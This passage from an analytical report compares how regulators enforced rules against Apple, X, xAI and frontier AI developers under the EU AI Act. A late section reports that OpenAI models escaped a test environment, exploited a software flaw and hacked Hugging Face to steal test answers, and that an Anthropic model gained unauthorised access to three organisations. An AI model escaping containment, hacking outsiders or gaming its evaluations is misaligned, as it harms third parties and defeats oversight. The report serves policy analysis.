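The court also lifted the suspension of the condition on Apple's commission, which was probably the condition that mattered most to Apple. Apple had six weeks to change the commission or face another €5 million a week, again up to €50 million. Three days before the deadline, ACM postponed it to April 2026 because Apple was discussing its fees with the European Commission under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. In March 2026 ACM postponed enforcement again, until six weeks after the highest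 Dutch administrative court rules on Apple's appeal.

ACM had a sensible reason not to negotiate in parallel with Brussels, and European rules may lower Apple's fees for many more developers than a Dutch order could. But more than four and a half years after ACM first ordered Apple to change the commission, the company had paid no penalty for keeping it.

### X closes its office in Brazil

X had threatened to defy Brazil's courts months before it did so. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered it to block accounts linked to misinformation about the January 2023 riot, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the court. In April 2024 Musk said that X would restore blocked accounts even if the company lost its Brazilian office and its profits fell. In the opinion explaining the later suspension, Moraes (2024) cites this statement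 as evidence that Musk intended to disobey. Moraes also opened a criminal investigation into Musk for obstructing justice.

The dispute that led to the suspension began in August with a narrower set of accounts. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the accounts were harassing a federal police officer who worked on Moraes's investigations and publishing photographs of the officer and family members, including a child. One account had posted a picture under the title "Wanted". For three weeks, X neither blocked the accounts nor appealed. Zanin (2024), another justice on the case, recounts that Moraes repeated the order and raised the daily fine on 16 August.

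The next day X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations immediately, but that the platform would remain available. It said that Moraes had threatened in a secret order to arrest its local representative, and that its Brazilian staff had no control over blocking content. X was right to worry about an employee facing prison over a decision made abroad. But closing the office would also have left Brazil with nobody to hold responsible and little to seize, while X kept its Brazilian users. Clearview is in much the same position in Europe.

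X also said that the court had not heard its many appeals. On 16 August a panel had dismissed an appeal by X in a case that Moraes called identical, ruling that the company had no interest of its own to protect and could not oppose the blocking of other people's accounts. X may have thought that another appeal was pointless, but that does not explain why it refused to appoint a new representative to receive court papers, as Brazilian law requires of foreign companies operating in the country.

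On 28 August Moraes gave Musk 24 hours to name a representative. The court delivered the summons through X itself, which it had never done before, according to Poynter (2024). Musk let the deadline pass, and on 30 August Moraes suspended the platform nationwide until X named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines. A five-judge panel that included Moraes upheld the suspension unanimously on 2 September. X had openly defied the court by announcing its refusal and continuing to ignore orders that were still in force.

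### Thirty-nine days without Brazilian users

X did not have enough money in Brazil to cover its fines. Moraes had ruled on 24 August that X and Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX, belonged to one "de facto economic group", and on 29 August the order froze the accounts of both. Starlink, which had about 150,000 subscribers in Brazil, appealed on the ground that it had no part in the case, and lost. It also told the telecoms regulator, Anatel, informally at first, that it would not block X for its customers, according to Fortune (2024).

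On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to the treasury. Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes* reports that R$11.07 million of this, or 60%, came from Starlink.

A week or so later many Brazilians could open X again, because small internet providers had trouble blocking its new address. An industry association said the providers could not do so without disrupting other services, according to La Página's *La agencia de telecomunicaciones de Brasil dijo que X incumplió la orden*. X called its return "inadvertent". Moraes fined it R$10 million for two days of renewed access.

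In late September X blocked nine accounts and named a representative. It still had to prove that it had paid its fines, which it said it would pay from its own funds, not Starlink's. X then sent the money to the wrong bank account, which delayed the service's return, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes restored the service on 8 October, after X paid about R$28.6 million (US$5.3 million).

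Estimates of X's Brazilian audience range from 20 million to 40 million. Macao News (2024) reported that many users moved to rivals such as Bluesky during the suspension, while demand for VPNs rose sharply. It also ranked X only ninth among social networks in Brazil, so most users probably already had an account on another network.

### What moved each company

| | Apple in the Netherlands | X in Brazil |
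|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | €5 million a week | Daily fines, R$5 million a day for renewed access, and the loss of the market |
| Daily penalty as a share of worldwide revenue | About 0.09% | About 14%, for the two days of renewed access |
| Limit | €50 million | None on the length of the suspension |
| Total paid | €50 million | R$28.6 million (about €5 million) |
| Other companies' assets | Not affected | Starlink's accounts frozen |
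| Time until compliance | 21 weeks after the deadline | 39 days after the suspension began |

The 14% is based on the assumption that X earns about US$2.5 billion a year, as in the Australian example. Apple's penalty per day was almost as large in dollars as X's, but Apple earned more than 100 times as much as X.

X's financial losses were too small to explain on their own why it gave way. The fines came to less than one day of its worldwide revenue. If Brazil provides 3% of that revenue, the suspension cost about US$8 million more, bringing the total to about two days' revenue. X could have afforded this for a long time. Losing users is more expensive, because people who have rebuilt their networks on a rival may not return when the block ends. X said that restoring access for "tens of millions of Brazilians" had been paramount, although a company would probably say so whatever its reasons.

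A block also changes the comparison between gain and penalty. Apple could keep the benefit of its rules while it paid the penalties, whereas X lost everything it earned in Brazil to protect a few accounts. X's losses grew every day, and Brazil did not have to collect them or defend the amount on appeal.

The seizure of Starlink's money may have contributed to X's compliance, because it made X's refusal expensive for a business that had its own Brazilian customers and needed Anatel's permission to operate. X did not comply immediately after the court froze Starlink's accounts or after it transferred the money, but it complied within weeks of both. The fines, the seizure and the suspension overlapped too closely to separate their effects. The daily fines in August, before the block, had clearly not been enough to make X comply.

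Apple could treat the Dutch penalty as a fixed price for delay. The €50 million was worth paying if delay had any value to Apple in the rest of the world, and its access to the Dutch market was never in doubt.

### Objections to Brazil's method

Brazil's suspension of X cut off more than 20 million users, and X blocked nine accounts to end it. Human Rights Watch objected that the suspension harmed the rights of millions of people, who could no longer follow or join discussions on subjects such as Brazil's forest fires. Moraes argued that X's defiance would expose voters to disinformation before October's municipal elections, but the suspension also kept voters off the platform for most of the campaign. X returned two days after the first round.

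The court also set a fine of R$50,000 (US$8,900) a day for anyone who reached X through a VPN, one hundredth of what X paid for each day that its service was accessible again. Justice Luiz Fux voted for the suspension but said that the decision should not apply to people and companies that had taken no part in the case, according to Brasil de Fato. O Jacaré's *OAB pedirá ao STF revisão de multa para usuário que acessar X* (2024) reported that Brazil's bar association said it would ask the court to review the fine. The fine on users was the hardest measure to justify, because ordinary users had not disobeyed any order and could not make X obey one.

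Moraes's role raised doubts about impartiality. He led the investigations on which the harassed officer worked, issued the account orders, set the fines and ordered the suspension. DFRLab's *Bolsonaro supporters launch X campaign before temporary ban, accusing Brazil of censorship* (2024) reports that jurists and politicians were concerned about the concentration of power in the Supreme Court, and that civil society groups had asked for more transparency. The court's best defense is that four other justices reviewed the suspension within three days and agreed with it. Their review answers the charge that Moraes acted alone, but it doesn't resolve whether he was too close to the case.

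Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee complain that Moraes and other Brazilian officials regularly order platforms to remove content worldwide and fine them daily if they refuse. An Australian judge refused to enforce a worldwide removal order in the Wakeley case. The complaint is strong where a Brazilian order removes speech that is legal elsewhere, but it does not apply to X's refusal to name a representative, which triggered the suspension.

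Starlink's treatment worries investors as well as free speech groups. Moraes relied on a rule that lets courts look past the legal separation between companies when someone abuses it, and on cases in which Brazilian courts made companies in one group pay each other's debts. He reasoned that Musk controlled both companies and had personally decided that X would disobey. But by the figures in Moraes's opinion, Musk held 50.5% of the shares in SpaceX, Starlink's parent. Other investors, who had no say in how X moderated its accounts, owned nearly half of a business that lost money over X's conduct. The objection would be weaker today, because X now belongs to SpaceX.

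### Why few regulators could do the same

Moraes was a Supreme Court judge enforcing the court's own orders. Brazil's code of civil procedure lets a judge take any coercive measure needed to secure compliance, so unlike Ofcom and the European Commission, he did not have to persuade another body first. ACM had to keep its penalties in reasonable proportion to the harm and to their purpose, and a judge still halved them.

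Proportionality would rule out a block in most cases even if regulators could order one. Removing the App Store from the Netherlands over payment rules would have hurt the dating apps that ACM was trying to help, along with other Dutch developers and iPhone owners. A block makes more sense against a company that refuses to answer to the courts at all, as X did, or for a short time against a serious and continuing harm, as when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. A block is also easier to order against a country's ninth most popular network than against a service that people use for work, banking or talking to their families.

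Officials may also face personal consequences for such decisions. The United States later imposed sanctions on Moraes, but has not sanctioned anyone at ACM. Any regulator thinking of blocking an American platform now has to consider whether its own government would support it.

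## xAI's gas turbines and building before the permit

Brazil's Supreme Court forced one of Musk's companies to obey it, but in Mississippi, state and federal officials sided with another, xAI. The company ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits to power its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, while regulators, residents and lawyers disagreed about whether it needed any. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit *before* it builds a major source of pollution. Such a rule works only if companies wait for an answer, and the same would be true of any rule requiring AI developers to get approval before they train or release a model. Frontier AI developers have a strong reason not to wait, because they can't train their next models without computing power.

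### Two sites on either side of a state line

xAI announced its first Memphis data centre, later called Colossus 1, in June 2024 and began installing turbines soon afterwards. The fullest timeline is the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, though the centre represents the company's opponents. When it asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits that August, the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

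Aerial photographs taken in April showed 35 turbines. Mayor Paul Young said only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 in use. On 17 June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue. xAI then removed the turbines its application did not cover, and on 2 July the county approved the other 15. The county also maintained that temporary turbines need no permit. When opponents appealed, the county's air pollution board dismissed the case as moot, meaning no live dispute remained.

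On the day of that appeal, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Its turbines supply a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | xAI starts up under a state exemption |
| December 2025 | 27 | Capacity reaches at least 495 megawatts |
| March 2026 | 33 | xAI adds six after the NAACP threatens to sue; the state approves a permanent plant of 41 |
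| May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP, which sued in April, asks for an injunction |
| July 2026 | 69 | The state sets dates for retiring them |

If the later turbines were the same size as the first 27, all 69 together could generate about 1,260 megawatts, slightly more than the permanent plant they were temporarily substituting for. xAI added the later turbines without telling the state in advance, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). The state regulator said xAI was not required to notify it. When asked whether there was any limit, the regulator said it was "evaluating the situation".

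### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

In July 2025, before the first turbines arrived, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality had told xAI that they would be exempt from permitting because they were mobile, each sitting on a trailer, and temporary, each staying for less than 12 months. Federal rules do exempt portable "nonroad engines". Because a regulator had agreed with xAI's reading of the law, the start of the Southaven project looks like a legal dispute rather than a test of resolve.

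The NAACP's lawyers replied that the exemption is meant for much smaller generators. Each Southaven turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is about 100 feet long. The NAACP also argues in its lawsuit that a state cannot exempt a plant from a federal requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*.

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule whose introduction says that a turbine on a trailer can "still be considered stationary". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, cautions that the parties may dispute whether this applies to permits needed before construction, because the rule concerned emission standards. Still, xAI now knew that the EPA's published wording went against its position, and it added 42 more turbines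 by the end of July. In Memphis, turbines had been removed after a threatened lawsuit, but in Southaven xAI added more after the NAACP gave notice of a lawsuit and then filed it. xAI may have trusted the state's exemption, but by then it was also learning how much it could build before anyone stopped it.

### Investment and pollution

Mississippi's officials wanted the project. Governor Tate Reeves, quoted in the Daily Herald, said xAI was building a "self-generating power facility", which he presented as protection for residents' electricity rates. That is a benefit if the data centre would otherwise draw hundreds of megawatts from the public grid. The state told the federal government that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to its economy. Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* that the state also says the lawsuit threatens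 its ability to regulate its own environment. In Tennessee, Memphis's council voted to spend a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI on the neighbourhoods closest to the company's sites.

The people living nearby bear most of the harm. In *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It estimates that each year the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the lungs, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Krystal Polk, who has asthma and owns a family home across the street, told Floodlight that she had emptied the house and given up her plan to retire there (*Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). Other residents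 have filed a proposed class action over noise and falling home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

xAI says it cares about being a good neighbour. It has promised sound walls, quieter turbines and new emission controls, and says it is removing the mobile units as permanent ones come online. Hundreds of people attended the state's hearing on the permanent plant in February 2026, and by the Southern Environmental Law Center's account nobody spoke in favour.

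### The federal government's attempt to end the lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters when regulators do not. The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, after giving the 60 days' notice that the law requires for some of these claims. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose civil penalties, which would go to the US Treasury.

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff in order to dismiss it. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so a private group cannot seek penalties that the government has chosen to forgo. It also calls Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". A Pentagon official declared that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in one operation.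 But the Justice Department told the judge that she had no role in assessing these reasons, because the decision was the government's alone.

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* says this was the first time the United States had intervened in such a suit against a private defendant and argued that the court must dismiss it. The department's view has some basis, since courts have long described citizen suits as a supplement to public enforcement. Greenberg Traurig points out, however, that enforcement discretion normally means choosing not to punish a known violation, whereas here the regulators had never required a permit. The EPA's position was also awkward. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, report that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the motion in July, six months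 after the agency had published the wording the plaintiffs relied on.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the EPA's administrator could join the case but not end it. The government had already appealed, treating the lack of a ruling as a refusal, and the federal appeals court had declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she found that the court was not bound by the state's view, though the state had "fairly notified" xAI of it, and that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She also held that citizens who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising the president's power.

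Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but her ruling removes its main defence. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has also filed a complaint asking the court to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the department's objection. The department may find more sympathy on appeal, since several judges on the appeals court raised similar concerns in a 2024 dissent, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. A company in xAI's position now has to guess whether the federal government will protect it as well as whether a regulator will act, and the department's later support for X in the EU court makes that protection seem more likely.

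### What an early start was worth

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The table shows the maximum for the first 27 turbines over one year.

| Way of counting | Maximum for one year |
|---|---|
| One violation a day for the whole plant | $45 million |
| One a day under each of the three sets of rules the NAACP cites | $136 million |
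| One a day for each turbine | $1.2 billion |
| One a day for each turbine under each set of rules | $3.7 billion |

The gain from starting early is harder to estimate. Cook and Chan put the cost of the data centre that the turbines power at $20 billion. If it would have stood idle without them, and money tied up in it costs 10% a year, the rate used in the earlier examples, the delay would have cost $2 billion a year. If half of the $20 billion went on chips that become obsolete in five years, each idle year would have wasted another $2 billion. On these assumptions, starting early was worth about $4 billion a year, or $11 million a day.

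This estimate is probably too high, because xAI might have found some power elsewhere and did not spend the whole $20 billion on the first day. But even a quarter of it, $1 billion a year, is 22 times the maximum penalty if the court treats the plant as a single violation.

The gain looks smaller if xAI could have obtained a permit quickly. Mississippi took 55 days to approve the permanent plant, and the county took about six months over the Memphis permit. If applying first would have delayed xAI by only two months, the early start was worth about $670 million. Fining xAI for one violation a day would still not have deterred it, but fining it for each turbine would have, because the fines accrue on every day without a permit, not only the days xAI saved. But the turbines might not have qualified for a permit without expensive pollution controls, and the permanent units were late, so two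 months is the most favourable assumption for deterrence.

The expected penalty is lower than any of these maximums. Brown could reasonably reduce the fine because xAI relied on the state's written view. The money would go to the Treasury, and the federal government is trying to stop the case.

An injunction is a much greater threat, because on these assumptions a shutdown would cost xAI $11 million a day. The NAACP asked for one on 6 May, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 August. Between May and the end of July, xAI added 23 turbines. In October the judge was still ruling on whether the case could go ahead.

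### What a later permit teaches other builders

Mississippi approved the 41 permanent turbines on 10 March 2026, three weeks after the hearing at which nobody supported them. By then xAI had been running its temporary plant for seven months, and refusing the permit would have left a working data centre without a lasting source of power. The state had favoured the project from the start and might well have approved the turbines even if xAI had waited. Building first may therefore have only got xAI its electricity sooner, which was what it needed most.

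The state also weakened its conditions once the plant was running. Its exemption was "contingent" on each turbine staying for less than 12 months, but on 30 July 2026 it let 13 of them stay longer, three by as much as five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. The 12-month limit also applies to each turbine separately. The newest may operate until 14 July 2027, so a plant made of temporary turbines can run for almost two years. In the chain-store model, a regulator that relaxes its own condition at the first deadline gives every later builder reason to doubt the others.

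The order has some merit because it gave the state its first fixed dates for shutting the turbines down, and xAI agreed to begin on 18 August. It also avoided an abrupt shutdown, which would have punished xAI for relying on the state's own advice. The state's mistake was exempting the turbines earlier without limiting their number. With a cap of 18, the state could have kept its promise to xAI without allowing the other 51.

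In Memphis, the later permit covered 15 turbines and imposed no penalty for the months when more than 30 had been running. Because the appeal was dismissed, nobody ruled on whether running them had been legal. A builder can learn from this to remove disputed equipment before a court or board rules on it.

Brown's rulings give builders a reason to be more cautious. Uber needed only Virginia's officials to back down, but Mississippi's approval did not stop the NAACP from suing. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to treat a state's agreement as important but not conclusive, particularly when federal wording points the other way. The value of that advice to the next AI developer in a hurry depends largely on the penalty. If Brown finds a violation and counts each turbine separately, waiting for a permit could be cheaper than building first. If she counts the whole plant as one, the maximum fine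 for a year would equal the value to xAI of about four days of its early start.

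## The first tests of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

xAI's dispute in Mississippi is about a law on air pollution. Two newer laws cover the AI models themselves. The EU's AI Act has set rules for frontier AI developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Neither has an enforcement record like Ireland's yet, so most of the evidence concerns which companies have complied, which have answered questions and how quickly the authorities have moved.

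### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act covers *general-purpose AI* (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its model, give information to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act classifies the most capable models as *GPAI models with systemic risk*, and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

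Providers of these models must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one, evaluate it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI escaping human control, hacking, harmful manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

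For a year, the EU AI Act's duties on model providers applied but nobody could enforce them. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A missing document for an older model is therefore not necessarily a breach.

### What the Commission can now demand

| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
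| Information | Demand technical documents, reports on a model and summaries of training data |
| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Access | Require the provider to open the model, including its source code |
| Measures | Require compliance or risk reduction, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

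*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted two weeks before the powers began, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the computers it runs on and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Without that rule, a company could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

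The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens proceedings, if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Ofcom, by comparison, has asked Parliament for a power to order interim steps. However, the AI Act's articles on GPAI models do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation. Australia's eSafety lost a similar case in August 2026, when a judge ruled that it had stretched a safety standard further than its governing Act allowed.

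A provider accused of a breach gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. X took 11 weeks to answer the Commission's findings under the Digital Services Act. The new rules still allow extensions, but only if the company asks before the deadline and justifies its request. Companies also cannot easily delay until it is too late to fine them, because the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, each information request restarts that period, and time spent in court does not count. As with X's fine, an appeal does not automatically suspend payment, so companies don't get the automatic delay that Meta and TikTok get in Ireland.

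The AI Act lets the Commission fine a GPAI provider for ignoring an order, but it does not provide for daily penalties like those X risked under the Digital Services Act for ignoring the Commission's orders. To increase the pressure on a provider that keeps refusing, the Commission would have to start another case or restrict the model.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine for withholding information or access as 1% of turnover, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3%, the same as for breaching the safety duties. A much lower ceiling for incomplete answers, like Australia's, can make it cheaper for a company to stay silent. Under the AI Act, a company cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence, although the Commission may still fine it less for ignoring a request than for breaching a safety duty.

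### Someone in Europe to answer the letters

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an EU representative in writing before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Providers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's documents available for the authorities. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Article 91 of the Act, the provider or its representative must supply whatever information the Commission requests.

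With a representative in place, regulators should have someone to accept legal papers, unlike the Greek consulate in New York, which could not find anybody to accept the papers about Clearview's fine. However, a representative need not hold any of the provider's money. The Commission's main leverage over a company without European assets is the company's desire to sell its model in Europe, and Clearview had no European business to lose. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download is harder to control, because copies stay in circulation after a recall.

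### About 40 people and a preference for dialogue

Published staff figures for the AI Office differ because they count different things. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates cutting-edge models at 36. The total of more than 140 includes people who do other work, such as promoting European AI companies. The figures of 36 and "over 40" probably describe the same unit, counted on different dates or with different kinds of staff included.

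About 40 people at the EU's AI Office supervise all the frontier AI developers that sell in Europe. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts can help, but most of them have jobs at universities. The office's workload has also grown because it now oversees systems such as Grok as well as the underlying models.

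The AI Office says in its guidance that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns, Wilson Sonsini reports. The European Commission has held such talks with providers since 2025. Dialogue is the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and it suits a small office whose staff know less about each model than its developers do.

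If a provider offers commitments during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as it did with TikTok's advertising archive. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues yield only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results because the talks are private. A developer can learn about a rival's dialogue only from what the Commission chooses to announce.

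### Refusals that broke no rule

Before August 2026, several developers declined to do something the Commission wanted, but none of the refusals was a breach, so they are not tests of resolve in the sense used for X in Brazil.

The best-known early test concerns the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how a provider can comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's requirements. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

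Both companies must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more, and more detailed, information requests. That threat is modest, but the Commission's credibility partly depends on carrying it out. If Meta never gets more questions than Google, other developers will see that Google gained nothing by signing. Meta's objection also has a reasonable basis. A code that adds duties the legislature never passed would raise the problem that Justice Raper found in eSafety's messaging standard, though the code, unlike the standard, is voluntary.

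The other refusal concerned access to models with unusual hacking skills. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. OpenAI was reportedly more willing to share its own cyber-capable model. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Sharing was voluntary at the time, but Virkkunen told Parliament that requests for information and access would "become mandatory" in August. Developers also have good reason to be careful about who can use a tool that finds security flaws, since sharing it with a public agency that could not protect it would be risky.

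These episodes still showed the Commission which developers to watch now that cooperation with the AI Office is compulsory, because some had cooperated more than others while it was voluntary. The first formal demand for access will be a better test, because a company that refuses will risk a fine.

### The first formal questions

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said some providers got no letter because the office had already been in close contact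 with them.

A separate batch of letters about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none.

These summaries may be better evidence of the law's credibility than the larger safety questions are. The Commission has supplied a template, anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, and writing one takes far less work than retraining a model. Openly failing to meet such an easy duty is one possible sign of a test, but there are other plausible explanations. Some of the models may be old enough that their summaries are not due until 2027. Some of the 30 may be small firms that do not know the rule. And a company facing copyright lawsuits may stay silent because it fears that an honest summary would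 help the plaintiffs, not because it wants to test the regulator.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the Commission's first letter risks a fine for failing to reply only after the Commission sends another request. Firms that don't intend to answer therefore gain some time, though much less than a lawsuit gives them. Before any decision on a safety question, at least the firms concerned will see how quickly the Commission follows up with those that stay silent.

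### The agents that broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

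OpenAI and Anthropic reported these incidents themselves and gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, so neither was openly defying regulators. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, objected that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. This account is from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

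It is not clear whether these letters were new. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech in Dublin on 14 October in which Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August letters. Five days earlier, she had told the Commission's expert panel that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

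### Whether the law reaches a test that went wrong

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly" excludes such activity. Scannell thinks that nobody who wrote the Act imagined an agent escaping during a test, and that it would be a stretch to say a company has put an escaped agent into service.

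The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face, so the plain wording supports Scannell's reading.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the office will not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the event to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison is intuitive, since the people harmed by an escape don't care whether the model was for sale. It is less convincing as a reading of the Act, because the same laboratory lapse would be lawful or unlawful depending on whom the agent happened to attack.

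Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In July, Virkkunen had stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models and their safeguards before putting them on the EU market. If a company later sells the model, the Commission could ask whether that assessment was good enough and treat the escape as evidence that it was not.

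This seems the stronger argument, because it penalises a poor assessment of a product on sale rather than the test itself. But it wouldn't apply to a company that never released the model in Europe, which would have no product to assess. The answer may therefore depend on whether the test came before the model's release. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which The Next Web calls the company's flagship, and the exemption covers only activity *before* a model goes on the market. Some lawyers also argue that a company that uses a model for its own internal work has already put it into service. Frontier AI developers often do that for weeks or months before release, so a ruling on this could matter more than a fine.

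If OpenAI or Anthropic contests the Commission's power, that will be a good-faith legal dispute like those Meta, X and TikTok had with Ofcom over data requests. The law's wording gives them a respectable case. The result would still matter to other developers, because a win for the companies would put the riskiest stage of a model's life outside the Commission's reach until the law changes.

### Formal investigations reported but not opened

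Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both companies have therefore answered, unlike Clearview.

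Opening proceedings would change less in law than the headlines suggest, because the July regulation already lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models and order interim measures without them. It would mainly be a public signal and a step towards a fine.

The Commission moved at about this speed against X. It opened that case less than four months after X's extra duties began and fined the company almost two years later. On the same timetable, a case that opens in December 2026 would end in late 2028, when the models that escaped will be several generations old. The law allows faster action, but the AI Office has never taken a case to a decision, and it will need to be careful with its first because the companies will probably appeal.

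Targeting OpenAI and Anthropic also has a drawback, because they attracted the Commission's attention by disclosing what happened. According to Euronews, the expert panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. A developer that has kept an escape quiet sees two competitors facing fines of up to 3% of turnover, and may conclude that silence is safer. Providers must report serious incidents, so concealment could itself be a breach, but it is punished only if discovered. The Commission's secure channel for whistleblowers makes discovery more likely. The Commission could further discourage concealment by reducing fines for prompt disclosure and greatly increasing them for concealment.

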